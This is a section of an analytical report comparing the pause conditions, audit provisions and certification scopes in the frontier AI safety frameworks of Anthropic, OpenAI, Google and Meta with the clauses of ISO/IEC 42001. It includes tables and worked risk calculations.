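| An efficacy threshold for each safeguard | Clause 8.3 calls for effectiveness but sets no measure | Accommodated |
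| Revising treatments that do not work | Clause 8.3 | Required |
| Management's acceptance of residual risk | Clause 6.1.3 | Required |
| Board and Trust approval when marginal risk plays a major role | Clause 6.1.3 names only designated management | Accommodated |
| Safeguards, or a standard of argument, fixed before a threshold is reached | Clause 6.1.3 leaves the developer free to include them in its process | Accommodated |

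## Pause conditions and the clauses on operational control and correction

A pause condition is a stated circumstance in which a developer will delay or stop training, internal use or release. It covers the case where a model is dangerous and the safeguards aren't ready. Under clause 6.1.3, management can accept the residual risk instead, so ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a developer to wait, though the developer's own framework may.

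### The conditions in force

Anthropic lists its pause conditions in Appendix A of version 3.4, which describes three scenarios. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automated R&D.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has that argument or no longer believes that its lead is significant.
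- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay".

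These scenarios leave a wide gap. If five competitors have highly capable models and four have strong safety measures, neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead and one competitor lacks them. Neither duty would apply even if Anthropic were 90% sure that each of the five had strong measures. If those judgements were independent, it would be only 59% sure that all five did (0.9⁵), which is hardly strong evidence. A model that crosses a weapons threshold but not the one for automated R&D doesn't trigger either duty. For cases outside the scenarios, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

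OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For Critical capability, the safeguards must do this during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Under its table of thresholds, OpenAI must also "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying these could take much less time than building them, so a mapping needs separate entries for the halt and for the duty to have sufficient safeguards during development.

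This wording may not remain after the planned rewrite of the framework. In November, OpenAI described its practice more broadly, saying that it pauses training or holds back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that a model must pass a safety review before advancing to each stage.

The first version of Google's framework explicitly provided for a hold. If a model reached an evaluation threshold before the mitigations were ready, Google DeepMind would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise evaluations. The current version instead has an acceptance rule that sets conditions for going ahead. In addition to the conditions for external deployment described earlier, the rule makes further development of a model at a misuse level depend on the security of its weights. Google can judge that security adequate if it matches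 what other developers apply to similar models. A model that fails these conditions isn't acceptable, which implies a hold, but the rule doesn't specify what has to stop or when. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a secondary summary, adds that a governance body must approve a safety case before general release.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, a substantial update of its earlier Frontier AI Framework. Meta then applied the new framework to its model Muse Spark, and the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels for release". The release therefore depended on a judgement of acceptability, much as at Google. A mapping of Meta's provisions on stopping should use the April 2026 framework, not its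 predecessor.

### Where a pause fits in the standard

A pause is a temporary form of risk avoidance, which is one of the treatment options under clause 6.1.3. The developer stops the activity that causes the risk until something changes, so its treatment plan should state what has to change.

The pause condition itself fits best under clause 8.1, which requires an organisation to establish criteria for the processes it needs and to control those processes according to them. Training, internal deployment and release are all such processes. "No run continues past this checkpoint until the security team has verified the controls on the weights" would be a criterion for training. The clause requires the developer to have criteria but does not prescribe this one or any other.

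Control A.6.2.5 calls for a deployment plan and for appropriate requirements to be met before deployment. Annex B's guidance on the control describes these requirements as release criteria, such as completed tests and management sign-off. OpenAI's rule for High capability fits under this control, as do Google's and Meta's release decisions. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level doesn't fit, because the control doesn't cover training. Whether the control covers use by the developer's own staff depends on how the developer defines deployment. A developer with highly capable agents should include internal use in the definition, because those agents can do damage before any customer has access.

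Clause 6.3 requires an organisation to make changes to its management system in a planned manner. It covers amendments to a pause condition, so mapping it to "we will delay" confuses changing a rule with following it. Clause 8.1's rule on operational changes applies to the pause itself, because a pause changes the developer's operations. An emergency halt, for example, may leave a half-trained model on servers whose monitoring staff have moved to other work.

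Clause 10.2 is the nearest the standard comes to requiring a pause, but it applies only after a developer has failed to meet a requirement. The developer must react to the nonconformity, control and correct it, and deal with the consequences. It must then look for similar cases, consider whether to remove the cause, and check that any corrective action worked. If a training run has gone past its own criterion, stopping the run is the obvious way to control the problem. But the developer could also bring its security up to the required level while the run continues, provided it controls the risk in the meantime.

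| Element | Nearest text in ISO/IEC 42001 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for training and release processes | Clause 8.1 | Required |
| Anthropic's two duties to delay | Clause 8.1 leaves the content of criteria to the organisation; clause 6.1.3 permits avoidance | Accommodated |
| OpenAI's halt until it has specified Critical safeguards | As above | Accommodated |
| Release only when safeguards have reduced the risk far enough | Control A.6.2.5 calls for release requirements but sets none of this kind | Accommodated |
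| Planned changes to a pause condition | Clause 6.3 | Required |
| A response when the developer breaks its own pause condition | Clause 10.2 | Required |

### When breaking a pause condition is a nonconformity

Breaking a pause condition is a nonconformity once the developer has written the condition into its AI management system.

A developer's training procedure requires the head of security to sign off before any run passes a certain checkpoint. On 3 May a run passes the checkpoint without the signature, and it continues until someone notices on 12 May. An auditor who compares the training log with the sign-off records can report a nonconformity against clause 8.1 without knowing whether the model was dangerous, because the developer did not control the process according to its own criterion. The same run would have conformed to the standard if the procedure had not required a signature.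 Under clause 10.2, the developer might find that its scheduling software starts the next phase automatically, install a lock, and check its other computing clusters for the same fault.

How much this protects anyone depends on how the developer has worded the condition. If a developer promises to "strongly consider" pausing, an auditor could find a breach only if nobody had considered it, and brief meeting minutes would be enough to show that someone had. The triggers in Appendix A are also difficult to audit because they depend on what Anthropic has evidence for. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. The appendix sets no deadline for that decision, so if nobody makes it, an auditor has no breach to record.

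A developer could turn the first scenario into an auditable criterion with a few additions:

- The Responsible Scaling Officer records every month whether any competitor has, or is likely to have within six months, a highly capable model.
- If the answer is no, staff stop training and deployment of the model within two days unless an approved safety argument is in place.
- Work resumes only after the chief executive and the officer have approved such an argument, or a later monthly record shows that the lead has gone.
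- Any exception needs a written reason and an end date.

If the procedure lets the chief executive waive a pause condition, a waiver that follows the procedure conforms to the standard, however dangerous the result. An auditor should therefore examine the rules for waiving the condition as carefully as its trigger.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

The protection also lasts only while the pause condition remains in the policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, restricted scaling more directly than the current version does.

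Under section 6.2 of that version, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that provided the same assurance. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from deployment and replace it with a less capable one, or delete its weights if the problem was security. Anthropic would also monitor models during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If one became at least as capable as the model that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place and sufficient.

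| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a pause in training | A model in pretraining needs ASL-3 security that Anthropic does not yet have | A highly capable model, together with a finding about competitors |
| What ends it | Sufficient ASL-3 security | A strong safety argument or the loss of the lead; in the second scenario, matching the competitors |
| Last resort for an existing model | Withdrawal, or deletion of the weights | None stated |
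| Preparation for a pause | Internal procedures and exercises | None stated |

Version 2.2 had weaknesses too. Anthropic expected interim measures to make withdrawal or deletion rarely necessary. It had not defined the safeguards for the next level, ASL-4, though it promised to identify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. By the time of the rewrite, ASL-3 protections had been running for nine months, so the pause for missing ASL-3 security had little remaining effect. The more important loss was the prospect of a similar pause at ASL-4.

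In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic attributed the change to a combination of three problems. The first was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. By the time a long laboratory trial was complete, more powerful models were available. The second problem was a political climate opposed to regulation, and the third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

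Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The press focused on what the company had given up, as the headlines of Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) show. GovAI worried mainly that other developers would follow.

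Anthropic's three problems do not support the new conditions equally well. The ambiguity of thresholds is a reason to write clearer triggers, but the new ones are probably more ambiguous. A company that can't tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold, even with full access to it, will find it harder still to get clear evidence about a competitor's unreleased model. Anthropic also credits the old requirements with pushing it to develop its classifiers, which is a reason to keep such requirements. The point about unilateral action is more persuasive. Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Even so, a company that can't promise to reach a level of security can still promise not to train beyond what its security can protect, and Anthropic's reason for not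 making that second promise is competition.

If Anthropic had written the pause from version 2.2 into its certified management system, clause 6.3 would have required it to plan the amendment. Removing a pause condition is arguably a significant change, so clause 8.2 would have called for a new risk assessment. Because the pause was a risk treatment, clause 6.1.3 would have required designated management to approve a revised treatment plan and accept any higher residual risk. The company would have had to record its reasons and who accepted the result, but no clause would have prevented the change.

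The timing of an amendment matters. Suppose a model meets the trigger for a pause on 1 March, training continues, and the developer deletes the pause condition on 20 March. The 19 days before the amendment remain a nonconformity, and clause 10.2 still applies to them. The developer might offer the deletion as its corrective action, since the clause allows changes to the management system where necessary. This would be reasonable if the rule were at fault, for example because it referred to a test that no longer existed. If training continued because the developer didn't want to lose three weeks, deleting the rule wouldn't address the cause. Anthropic avoided this problem by restructuring its policy before reaching the higher levels.

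### Whether continual improvement forbids weakening

Clause 10.1 requires an organisation to continually improve the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of its AI management system, and clause 5.2 requires its AI policy to include a commitment to do so. One could object that a developer that drops a pause condition makes its management system worse, and so meets neither clause.

The wording doesn't support this. The duty applies to the management system as a whole, and none of the three qualities measures how strict a particular safeguard is. ISO/IEC defines effectiveness by how far an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a developer can become more effective in this sense by planning for less. It could also argue that a condition it cannot meet was unsuitable. Anthropic made a similar argument about the higher safety levels.

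Improvement is also a recurring activity, so an auditor would judge it over time and across the system. Anthropic could have cited the Risk Reports, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the provisions for external review, all added in the same rewrite. These may or may not make up for the loss of the pause condition, but clause 10.1 provides no method for weighing them against it.

The objection is stronger when a developer has set a relevant objective under clause 6.2, such as reducing the chance of catastrophic misuse each year. An auditor could then ask how removing the pause is consistent with that objective, and the developer would have a problem if it had no answer. However, the developer is also free to change the objective.

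A developer that wants its pause condition to last could limit its own power to amend it. For instance, it could adopt a rule that the condition cannot be weakened for a model once its training has begun. The developer could repeal this rule too, but doing so during a training run would be conspicuous, and the auditor would see the dates. Clause 6.3 allows such a rule but does not require it.

### Conditions that depend on rivals

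Several of the conditions above change according to what other developers do. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust the safeguards it requires in a category if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may do this only if all of the following hold:

- The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
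- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

When Anthropic argues from marginal risk, its Risk Report must explain how the comparison with competitors affected its assessment, what benefits would come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties are in addition to the comparison itself and the approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust described earlier. Anthropic also undertakes to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

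Google considers rivals' models when deciding whether to accept residual risk from misuse. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, the marginal risk of its own external deployment is "likely low". The acceptance rule doesn't require Google to acknowledge publicly that it relied on this reasoning, get extra approval, or stay ahead of the rival.

In the second scenario in Anthropic's Appendix A, Anthropic has a duty to delay because its competitors are careful. Competitors' conduct can therefore tighten a pause condition as well as loosen it. In either case, the developer needs reliable information about its competitors, which have reasons to keep it secret.

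There is a serious case for using marginal risk. If anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, withholding a second one protects few people and deprives others of its benefits. But every developer can reason the same way. Two companies could keep both models safe by each holding back as long as the other does, but if each instead treats the other's unguarded model as its baseline, both can release unguarded models without either finding that it has added any risk.

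Clause 6.1.1 lets the organisation choose the baseline, so its risk criteria can be absolute or marginal. But a developer should choose before it sees its results. If its written criterion limits absolute risk and its assessment covers only marginal risk, an auditor can object that the developer has not made the comparison between result and criterion that clause 6.1.2 requires.

### The example measured against a rival

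In the invented example from the earlier sections, there are 1,000 attempted biological attacks a year, and the unguarded model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000. This adds 0.009 successful attacks a year, which is above the limit of 0.0002.

Now suppose that a rival has already released an equivalent model with no safeguards. Attackers can use the rival's model, so their chance of success is 1 in 100,000 before the developer releases anything. If the number of attempts stays the same, the risk added by an unguarded release is:

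1,000 × (0.00001 − 0.00001) = 0

The same model that exceeded the limit by a factor of 45 now passes without any safeguards. A change of baseline also removes the differences between stronger and weaker safeguards:

| Safeguards on the developer's model | Added attacks a year, compared with a world without such models | Added attacks a year, compared with a world that has the rival's model |
|---|---|---|
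| None | 0.009 (fails) | About 0 (passes) |
| Block 95% of added successes | 0.00045 (fails) | About 0 (passes) |
| Block 98% of added successes | 0.00018 (passes) | About 0 (passes) |

The true figure would be slightly above zero, because a second model may be cheaper, easier to use or available in more countries. Each additional attempt adds 0.00001 expected attacks, so 20 more attempts a year, an increase of only 2%, would use up the whole limit. No developer could estimate the number of attempts that precisely.

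OpenAI's third condition would rule out a release with no safeguards, since it requires OpenAI's safeguards to be more protective than the rival's. But if the rival blocks nothing, a filter that stops just 10% of the added successes is more protective. Compared with a world without such models, that release would add 0.0081 attacks a year, about 40 times the limit. Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure has no similar minimum. A different part of Anthropic's policy protects against a release without safeguards, by including the ASL-3 protections for biological weapons among the measures the company plans to maintain regardless of its competitors.

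The marginal result also depends on the rival not adding effective safeguards. If the rival later adds safeguards that block 98% of the added successes, its model accounts for only 0.00018 added attacks a year. The developer's unguarded model then adds 0.00882, or 44 times the limit, although the developer has changed nothing. A developer that relies on a rival's model for its baseline should therefore list a change in the rival's safeguards as a trigger for a new risk assessment under clause 8.2, and make its release approval expire when those safeguards change.

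## Reviews, audits and what a certificate would attest

Thresholds, safeguards and pause conditions work only if someone in the company applies them and someone else checks. ISO/IEC 42001 covers this in clauses 5 and 9, and developers cover it in the governance chapters of their frameworks. Both kinds of document set out who decides and who checks, so they should match most closely here. They overlap considerably, but the standard requires stricter checks inside the company than the published frameworks describe, and the frameworks add oversight above the chief executive, which no clause requires.

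### Leadership, policy and roles

Clause 5.1 makes top management accountable for the AI management system. Top management must ensure that the AI policy and objectives fit the organisation's strategy, build the system's requirements into ordinary business processes, provide resources and see that the system achieves its intended results. Under clause 5.2, the AI policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a basis for setting objectives and include the commitments mentioned earlier to meet applicable requirements and to improve continually. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibility and authority for ensuring that the system conforms to the standard and for reporting to top management on its performance.

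Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a natural choice for both tasks in clause 5.3. Besides approving Risk Reports with the chief executive, the officer proposes changes to the policy, oversees its implementation and the resources for it, and checks that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. The officer also makes judgement calls on what the policy means and receives reports of breaches. The standard permits this post but requires only that someone be responsible for the tasks, so an auditor would have no objection if Anthropic abolished the post and gave them to somebody else.

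OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the head of its safety organisation oversee the design and implementation of the Preparedness Framework and the company's adherence to it. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. This arrangement can satisfy clause 5.3, which does not cover security of tenure. However, members who often recommend against a release can serve another term only if the person they advise reappoints them.

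Each company also has a body that can monitor its chief executive's work. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review decisions and demand reports from management. Anthropic regularly briefs its Long-Term Benefit Trust on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has also had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

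Clause 5 does not require such a body. ISO defines top management as the person or group directing and controlling the organisation at the highest level. Under a note to that definition, if the management system covers only part of an organisation, the term means those who direct that part. A company could therefore certify its cloud business with the cloud division's leaders as top management, even though they may have no say in whether the company's research laboratory trains its next model.

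### Monitoring, internal audit and management review

Clause 9.1 requires an organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, how and when to do so, and when to analyse the results. It must also evaluate the performance and effectiveness of its AI management system and keep the evidence. A frontier developer could track how many days it takes to publish an analysis after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, or how long a known jailbreak goes unfixed. Anthropic's public grading of its Frontier Safety Roadmap would also count as evidence, though it measures progress on planned work rather than how well existing processes run.

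Clause 9.2 requires internal audits to check the management system against both the standard's requirements and the organisation's own. The organisation must have an audit programme that sets the frequency, methods and responsibilities, and must define the objectives, criteria and scope of each audit. It must also choose auditors so that the process is objective and impartial, and report the results to the relevant managers.

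The frameworks say little about internal audit. Anthropic promises to "regularly conduct an internal review of our implementation of this policy" but doesn't specify who conducts it, how often or against what criteria. The Responsible Scaling Officer could hardly conduct it, because they approved many of the decisions under review. OpenAI has the same difficulty with the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees adherence to the framework and also makes recommendations on individual deployments. An auditor could object if OpenAI counted the group's review of its own recommendations as an internal audit.

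Either company may run proper audits that its framework doesn't mention. Anthropic must have an internal audit programme for whatever its certificate covers, because certification requires one. It could also use its annual third-party procedural review as an internal audit, since ISO counts an audit as internal when an outside party conducts it on the organisation's behalf. The review would have to be broader, because it assesses only the "main procedural commitments" in the policy, while clause 9.2 covers all the organisation's own requirements for its management system and those of the standard.

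Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the management system at planned intervals for its continuing suitability, adequacy and effectiveness. The review must consider actions from earlier reviews, changes in the organisation's circumstances and in interested parties' expectations, trends in nonconformities, monitoring results, audit results and opportunities for improvement. Management must then make decisions based on the review and record them.

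OpenAI comes close to the management review required by clause 9.3 when it commits to reviewing its framework "for continued sufficiency at least once a year". But that commitment concerns the framework's text, and a management review also examines how the company has followed it. If three of a developer's last ten assessments were late, executives who discussed only the wording of the thresholds would miss information that clause 9.3 requires them to consider. Anthropic's review of earlier Risk Reports covers more of the required inputs, including changed safeguards and missed goals, but not audit results or trends in nonconformities.

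### Reporting concerns

Control A.3.3 calls for a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system throughout its life cycle. Under the guidance in Annex B, the process should offer confidentiality or anonymity, give investigators suitable powers, allow timely escalation to management and protect people from reprisals. A frontier laboratory would struggle to justify excluding this control.

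Anthropic's process follows the advice closely and goes beyond it:

- Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own name. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and other recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the officer.
- If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.
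- Anthropic investigates promptly, corrects what it confirms and documents both the report and its findings.
- The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. It hears promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.
- Anthropic protects those who report from retaliation and does not use non-disparagement terms to stop present or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

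The quarterly update matters most for a reader worried about cover-ups, because it stops the executives who run the process from withholding the number of complaints from the board. The board still relies on those executives for the details.

Control A.3.3 covers a wider range of concerns than Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An engineer who believes a customer's hiring tool discriminates has a concern under A.3.3, but is not reporting a breach of the policy. The same is true of someone who thinks Anthropic followed the policy and still made a dangerous decision. For such cases, Anthropic (2025) described two further channels in the August 2025 edition of its Transparency Hub: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is worded slightly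 more broadly than Anthropic's policy, since employees can raise concerns about its implementation as well as violations. It gives fewer details and refers to a separate Raising Concerns Policy.

### Who can change the rules

Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it approves a change to the policy, but does not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. Because Anthropic can publish on the day itself, outsiders may have no chance to object before a change takes effect.

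OpenAI handles amendments to its framework like its other decisions. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposal and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The person who has to follow the framework can therefore also change it, though the board can reverse the decision.

Both procedures would pass an audit, because clause 5.2 requires top management to establish the AI policy and clause 6.3 requires only that the organization plan changes to the management system. Anthropic's procedure is stricter because the executives who propose a change do not make the final decision.

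| Element | Nearest text in ISO/IEC 42001 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Someone responsible for conformity and for reporting on performance | Clause 5.3 | Required |
| The posts of Responsible Scaling Officer and Safety Advisory Group member | Clause 5.3 leaves the form to top management | Accommodated |
| Oversight by a board committee or the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Clause 5 places duties on top management only | Accommodated |
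| Anthropic's regular internal review | Clause 9.2, which adds impartial auditors and a planned programme | Required |
| OpenAI's yearly review of its framework | Clause 9.3 requires a review of the whole system at planned intervals | Required, apart from the yearly interval |
| A process for reporting concerns | Control A.3.3 | Required if the developer includes the control |
| Quarterly reports to the board on alleged breaches | Annex B advises timely escalation to management | Accommodated |
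| Board approval and publication of changes | Clauses 5.2 and 6.3 | Accommodated |
| Third-party procedural review | Clause 9.2 allows outside auditors | Accommodated |
| External review of Risk Reports | Clause 9.1 leaves methods of evaluation to the organisation | Accommodated |

Anthropic's governance therefore fits the standard as closely as expected on the basic duties of assigning responsibility, conducting reviews and providing a channel for concerns. The standard accommodates but does not require the features that give that governance most of its independence, so a developer could drop them all and keep its certificate.

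### How certification works

ISO writes standards but does not certify companies. A company hires a certification body, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. Schellman issued Anthropic's certificate under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the general rules for certification bodies. In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors examine the documents and decide whether the organisation is ready for the second stage, when they check whether people follow the system in practice. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the certification decision. The certification body must not have consulted for the client on the same system. The client must correct any major nonconformity the auditors find before receiving a certificate.

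Salesforce's certificate for several AI services, for example, runs from 30 September 2025 to 29 September 2028, with annual surveillance audits and a renewal audit at the end (*ISO 42001:2023*, 2025). A surveillance audit is smaller than the initial audit and concentrates on selected parts of the management system, including internal audits, management reviews and action on earlier findings.

Frontier frameworks can change several times within the period an audit covers. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and published seven new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the next eighteen months. A January 2027 audit covering the previous twelve months would span six versions: version 2.2, which was in force until 24 February 2026, and the five that followed. Auditors would first need to establish which version applied to each decision they examined.

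ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. An unsigned web page titled *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the main subjects of ISO/IEC 42006 as auditor competence, the calculation of audit time and the content of certification documents. The page is unreliable on dates. It dates Schellman's accreditation to January 2026, but IBM, a Schellman client, dates it to 2024, and Schellman had certified Anthropic by January 2025. The page's list of subjects is still plausible, because a general standard for certification bodies needs additions on these points for a new field.

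How much a certificate is worth depends partly on what the auditor knows and how long the audit lasts. An auditor who doesn't know how developers draw out a model's abilities won't know to ask whether a test was realistic, and one with two days on site will examine fewer records than one with ten. Schellman issued Anthropic's first certificate before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so its requirements could only have influenced later audits.

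### Evidence for a threshold decision

Suppose that on 10 April a developer decides that a new model has not crossed its threshold for novel biological weapons, and releases the model on 20 April. The framework forms part of its certified management system. An auditor visiting the following January could ask for:

- the version of the framework in force on 10 April, with the wording of the threshold;
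- the written method for the assessment, and the settings and results of each test;
- proof that the assessors were competent, which clause 7.2 requires;
- objections from colleagues and the replies to them;
- the dated approval and, where relevant, the acceptance of residual risk;
- the release log, to confirm that the approval came first.

The auditor would also interview the people involved and compare their accounts with the documents. As well as checking what supports each approval, the auditor should pick models from the release log, or from a list of training runs and internal deployments, and look for the decision behind each one. Starting only from the approvals would never reveal a model that has none.

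OpenAI's framework would give auditors usable records, because the company commits to compiling a Capabilities Report and documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. But OpenAI's leadership may decide without the group, so a file with no recommendation from the group could still conform to the framework, unless OpenAI's internal procedures require a written reason for proceeding without one.

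Auditors examine samples, which can miss a great deal. Imagine that a developer made 40 threshold decisions in a year and that 4 of them lacked a valid approval. An auditor who picks 5 at random has a 57% chance of seeing none of the faulty ones:

(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.57

With 10 files the chance is still 30%. Random selection makes little sense in any case when it gives a decision on a minor update the same weight as one on the company's most capable model. A sensible auditor would choose the most consequential decisions and sample the rest at random.

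Secrecy can further limit the evidence an auditor sees. Results on novel weapons are among the most sensitive information a developer has, and Anthropic restricts some of its risk material even among its own staff. An auditor who sees only the cover page of an evaluation can confirm that the document exists and is dated, but can't tell whether it supports the developer's decision.

### A sound process and a safe model

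Suppose the developer's testers spent two days trying to get dangerous help from the model, whereas a skilled attacker would spend two months. The testers followed the written method, an independent colleague commented, and the right executive signed. The decision appears to conform, but a biosecurity expert might still conclude that the tests provide almost no evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

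Clause 6.1.2 calls for an assessment process that can produce valid results, so the auditor can still ask how the developer knows that two days are enough. A developer with no answer risks a nonconformity. If it gives a reasoned analysis that later turns out to be wrong, the auditor has little basis for overruling it, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum effort for a test.

Conversely, an audit can find a nonconformity even when the model is harmless, as with the training run that went past its checkpoint without sign-off. The finding is still useful because the same gap might let a dangerous model through next time.

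EY CertifyPoint warns on Google's quality management certificate that the document is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" and that it gives no immunity from legal obligations. The certificate covers a different ISO standard from ISO/IEC 42001, but it relies on the same system of sample-based audits.

Companies tend to describe certification more generously. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes accredited certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". This is fair if it means that an outside body found processes for managing risk in operation within the certificate's scope. Many readers will take "risk frameworks" to include the Responsible Scaling Policy, but they would need to know the scope to tell whether the certificate covers it. Even a validated process can lead to a mistaken conclusion.

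IBM reports that Schellman certified the management system behind its Granite models in under three months, with no nonconformities, and presents this as proof of mature governance. The result may well reflect mature governance, but the number of findings also depends on the size of the sample and how demanding IBM's own rules were. Auditors can find more nonconformities at a developer with strict rules, so a clean audit at one company and three findings at another do not show which company is safer.

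### Who is certified, and for what

Every certificate has a scope, which states the activities, products or services that the auditors covered. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) defines a product as in scope for the company's own audits when the assessed controls cover it. The following information about ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the companies' own pages.

| Developer | What the company says is certified |
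|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system, with no list of products or activities |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot; Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| IBM | The Granite models |
| OpenAI | No ISO/IEC 42001 certificate listed on 28 July 2026 |

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier laboratories to have one. It wrote that the certification "builds on" earlier work, including the Responsible Scaling Policy. That wording presents the policy as background to the certificate and leaves unclear whether Schellman audited Anthropic against the policy.

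Two other pages give little information about the certificate's scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry dated 21 October 2025, which describes the standard in general terms but gives no scope. An Anthropic help article lists the certificate among the company's credentials and notes that the article applies to commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API. This might suggest a scope centred on products, but the article doesn't define the scope, and Anthropic could equally have certified its model development as a whole.

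The public descriptions therefore do not show whether Anthropic's certificate covers its safety framework. If the 2025 audit did include the framework, it examined version 2.0 from October 2024, which predates the February 2026 rewrite.

Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's certification on 18 December 2024 in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the three offerings in the table. The list does not include Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models and applies the Frontier Safety Framework to them. Auditors of the Gemini app might examine how Google decides that a new model is fit for the app. Whether they would also examine Google DeepMind's decision on a critical capability level depends on the certificate's scope. Google Cloud also writes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", which agrees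 with the earlier reading of Annex A.

Microsoft has certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that offers models from several developers. It also has its 365 Copilot products audited regularly, and makes the certificate and audit report available on its Service Trust Portal. A customer who uses an OpenAI model through Azure may therefore be using a certified service, but the certificate concerns how Microsoft manages that service. Microsoft's auditors have no authority over OpenAI's decision to train the model or treat it as safe to release.

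OpenAI's page on product audits covers ten products and six audit programmes, including ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 27701 for privacy, but not ISO/IEC 42001. Companies usually publicise a certificate that customers ask for, so OpenAI probably did not have ISO/IEC 42001 certification in July 2026, though its absence from the page isn't proof. This fits the claim in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework that the standard had "informed" its approach, which is weaker than a claim of certification.

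None of these lists names a frontier safety framework, but the certificates themselves could show whether one is covered. Anyone can search Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* for certified clients by company name, certificate number or standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires a certification body to tell anyone who asks what a client's certificate covers, except in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. A customer should ask whether the scope includes model training and internal deployment, whether auditors use the safety framework as one of their criteria, and which version of it they last used.

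### The certificate beside Anthropic's own reviews

Anthropic has committed to two other kinds of outside scrutiny. About once a year, it commissions a third party to review whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments. It also provides for outside experts to review some of its Risk Reports.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Procedural review | External review of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
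| Criteria | The standard and the company's own management system | The policy's main procedural commitments | The evidence and reasoning in the report |
| Reviewer | Accredited certification body | Third party, with no stated qualifications | Experts who meet tests of competence and independence |
| Timing | Yearly, with renewal after three years | About yearly | Under certain conditions, or when the Trust asks |
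| Judges whether the risk conclusion is sound | No | No | Yes |
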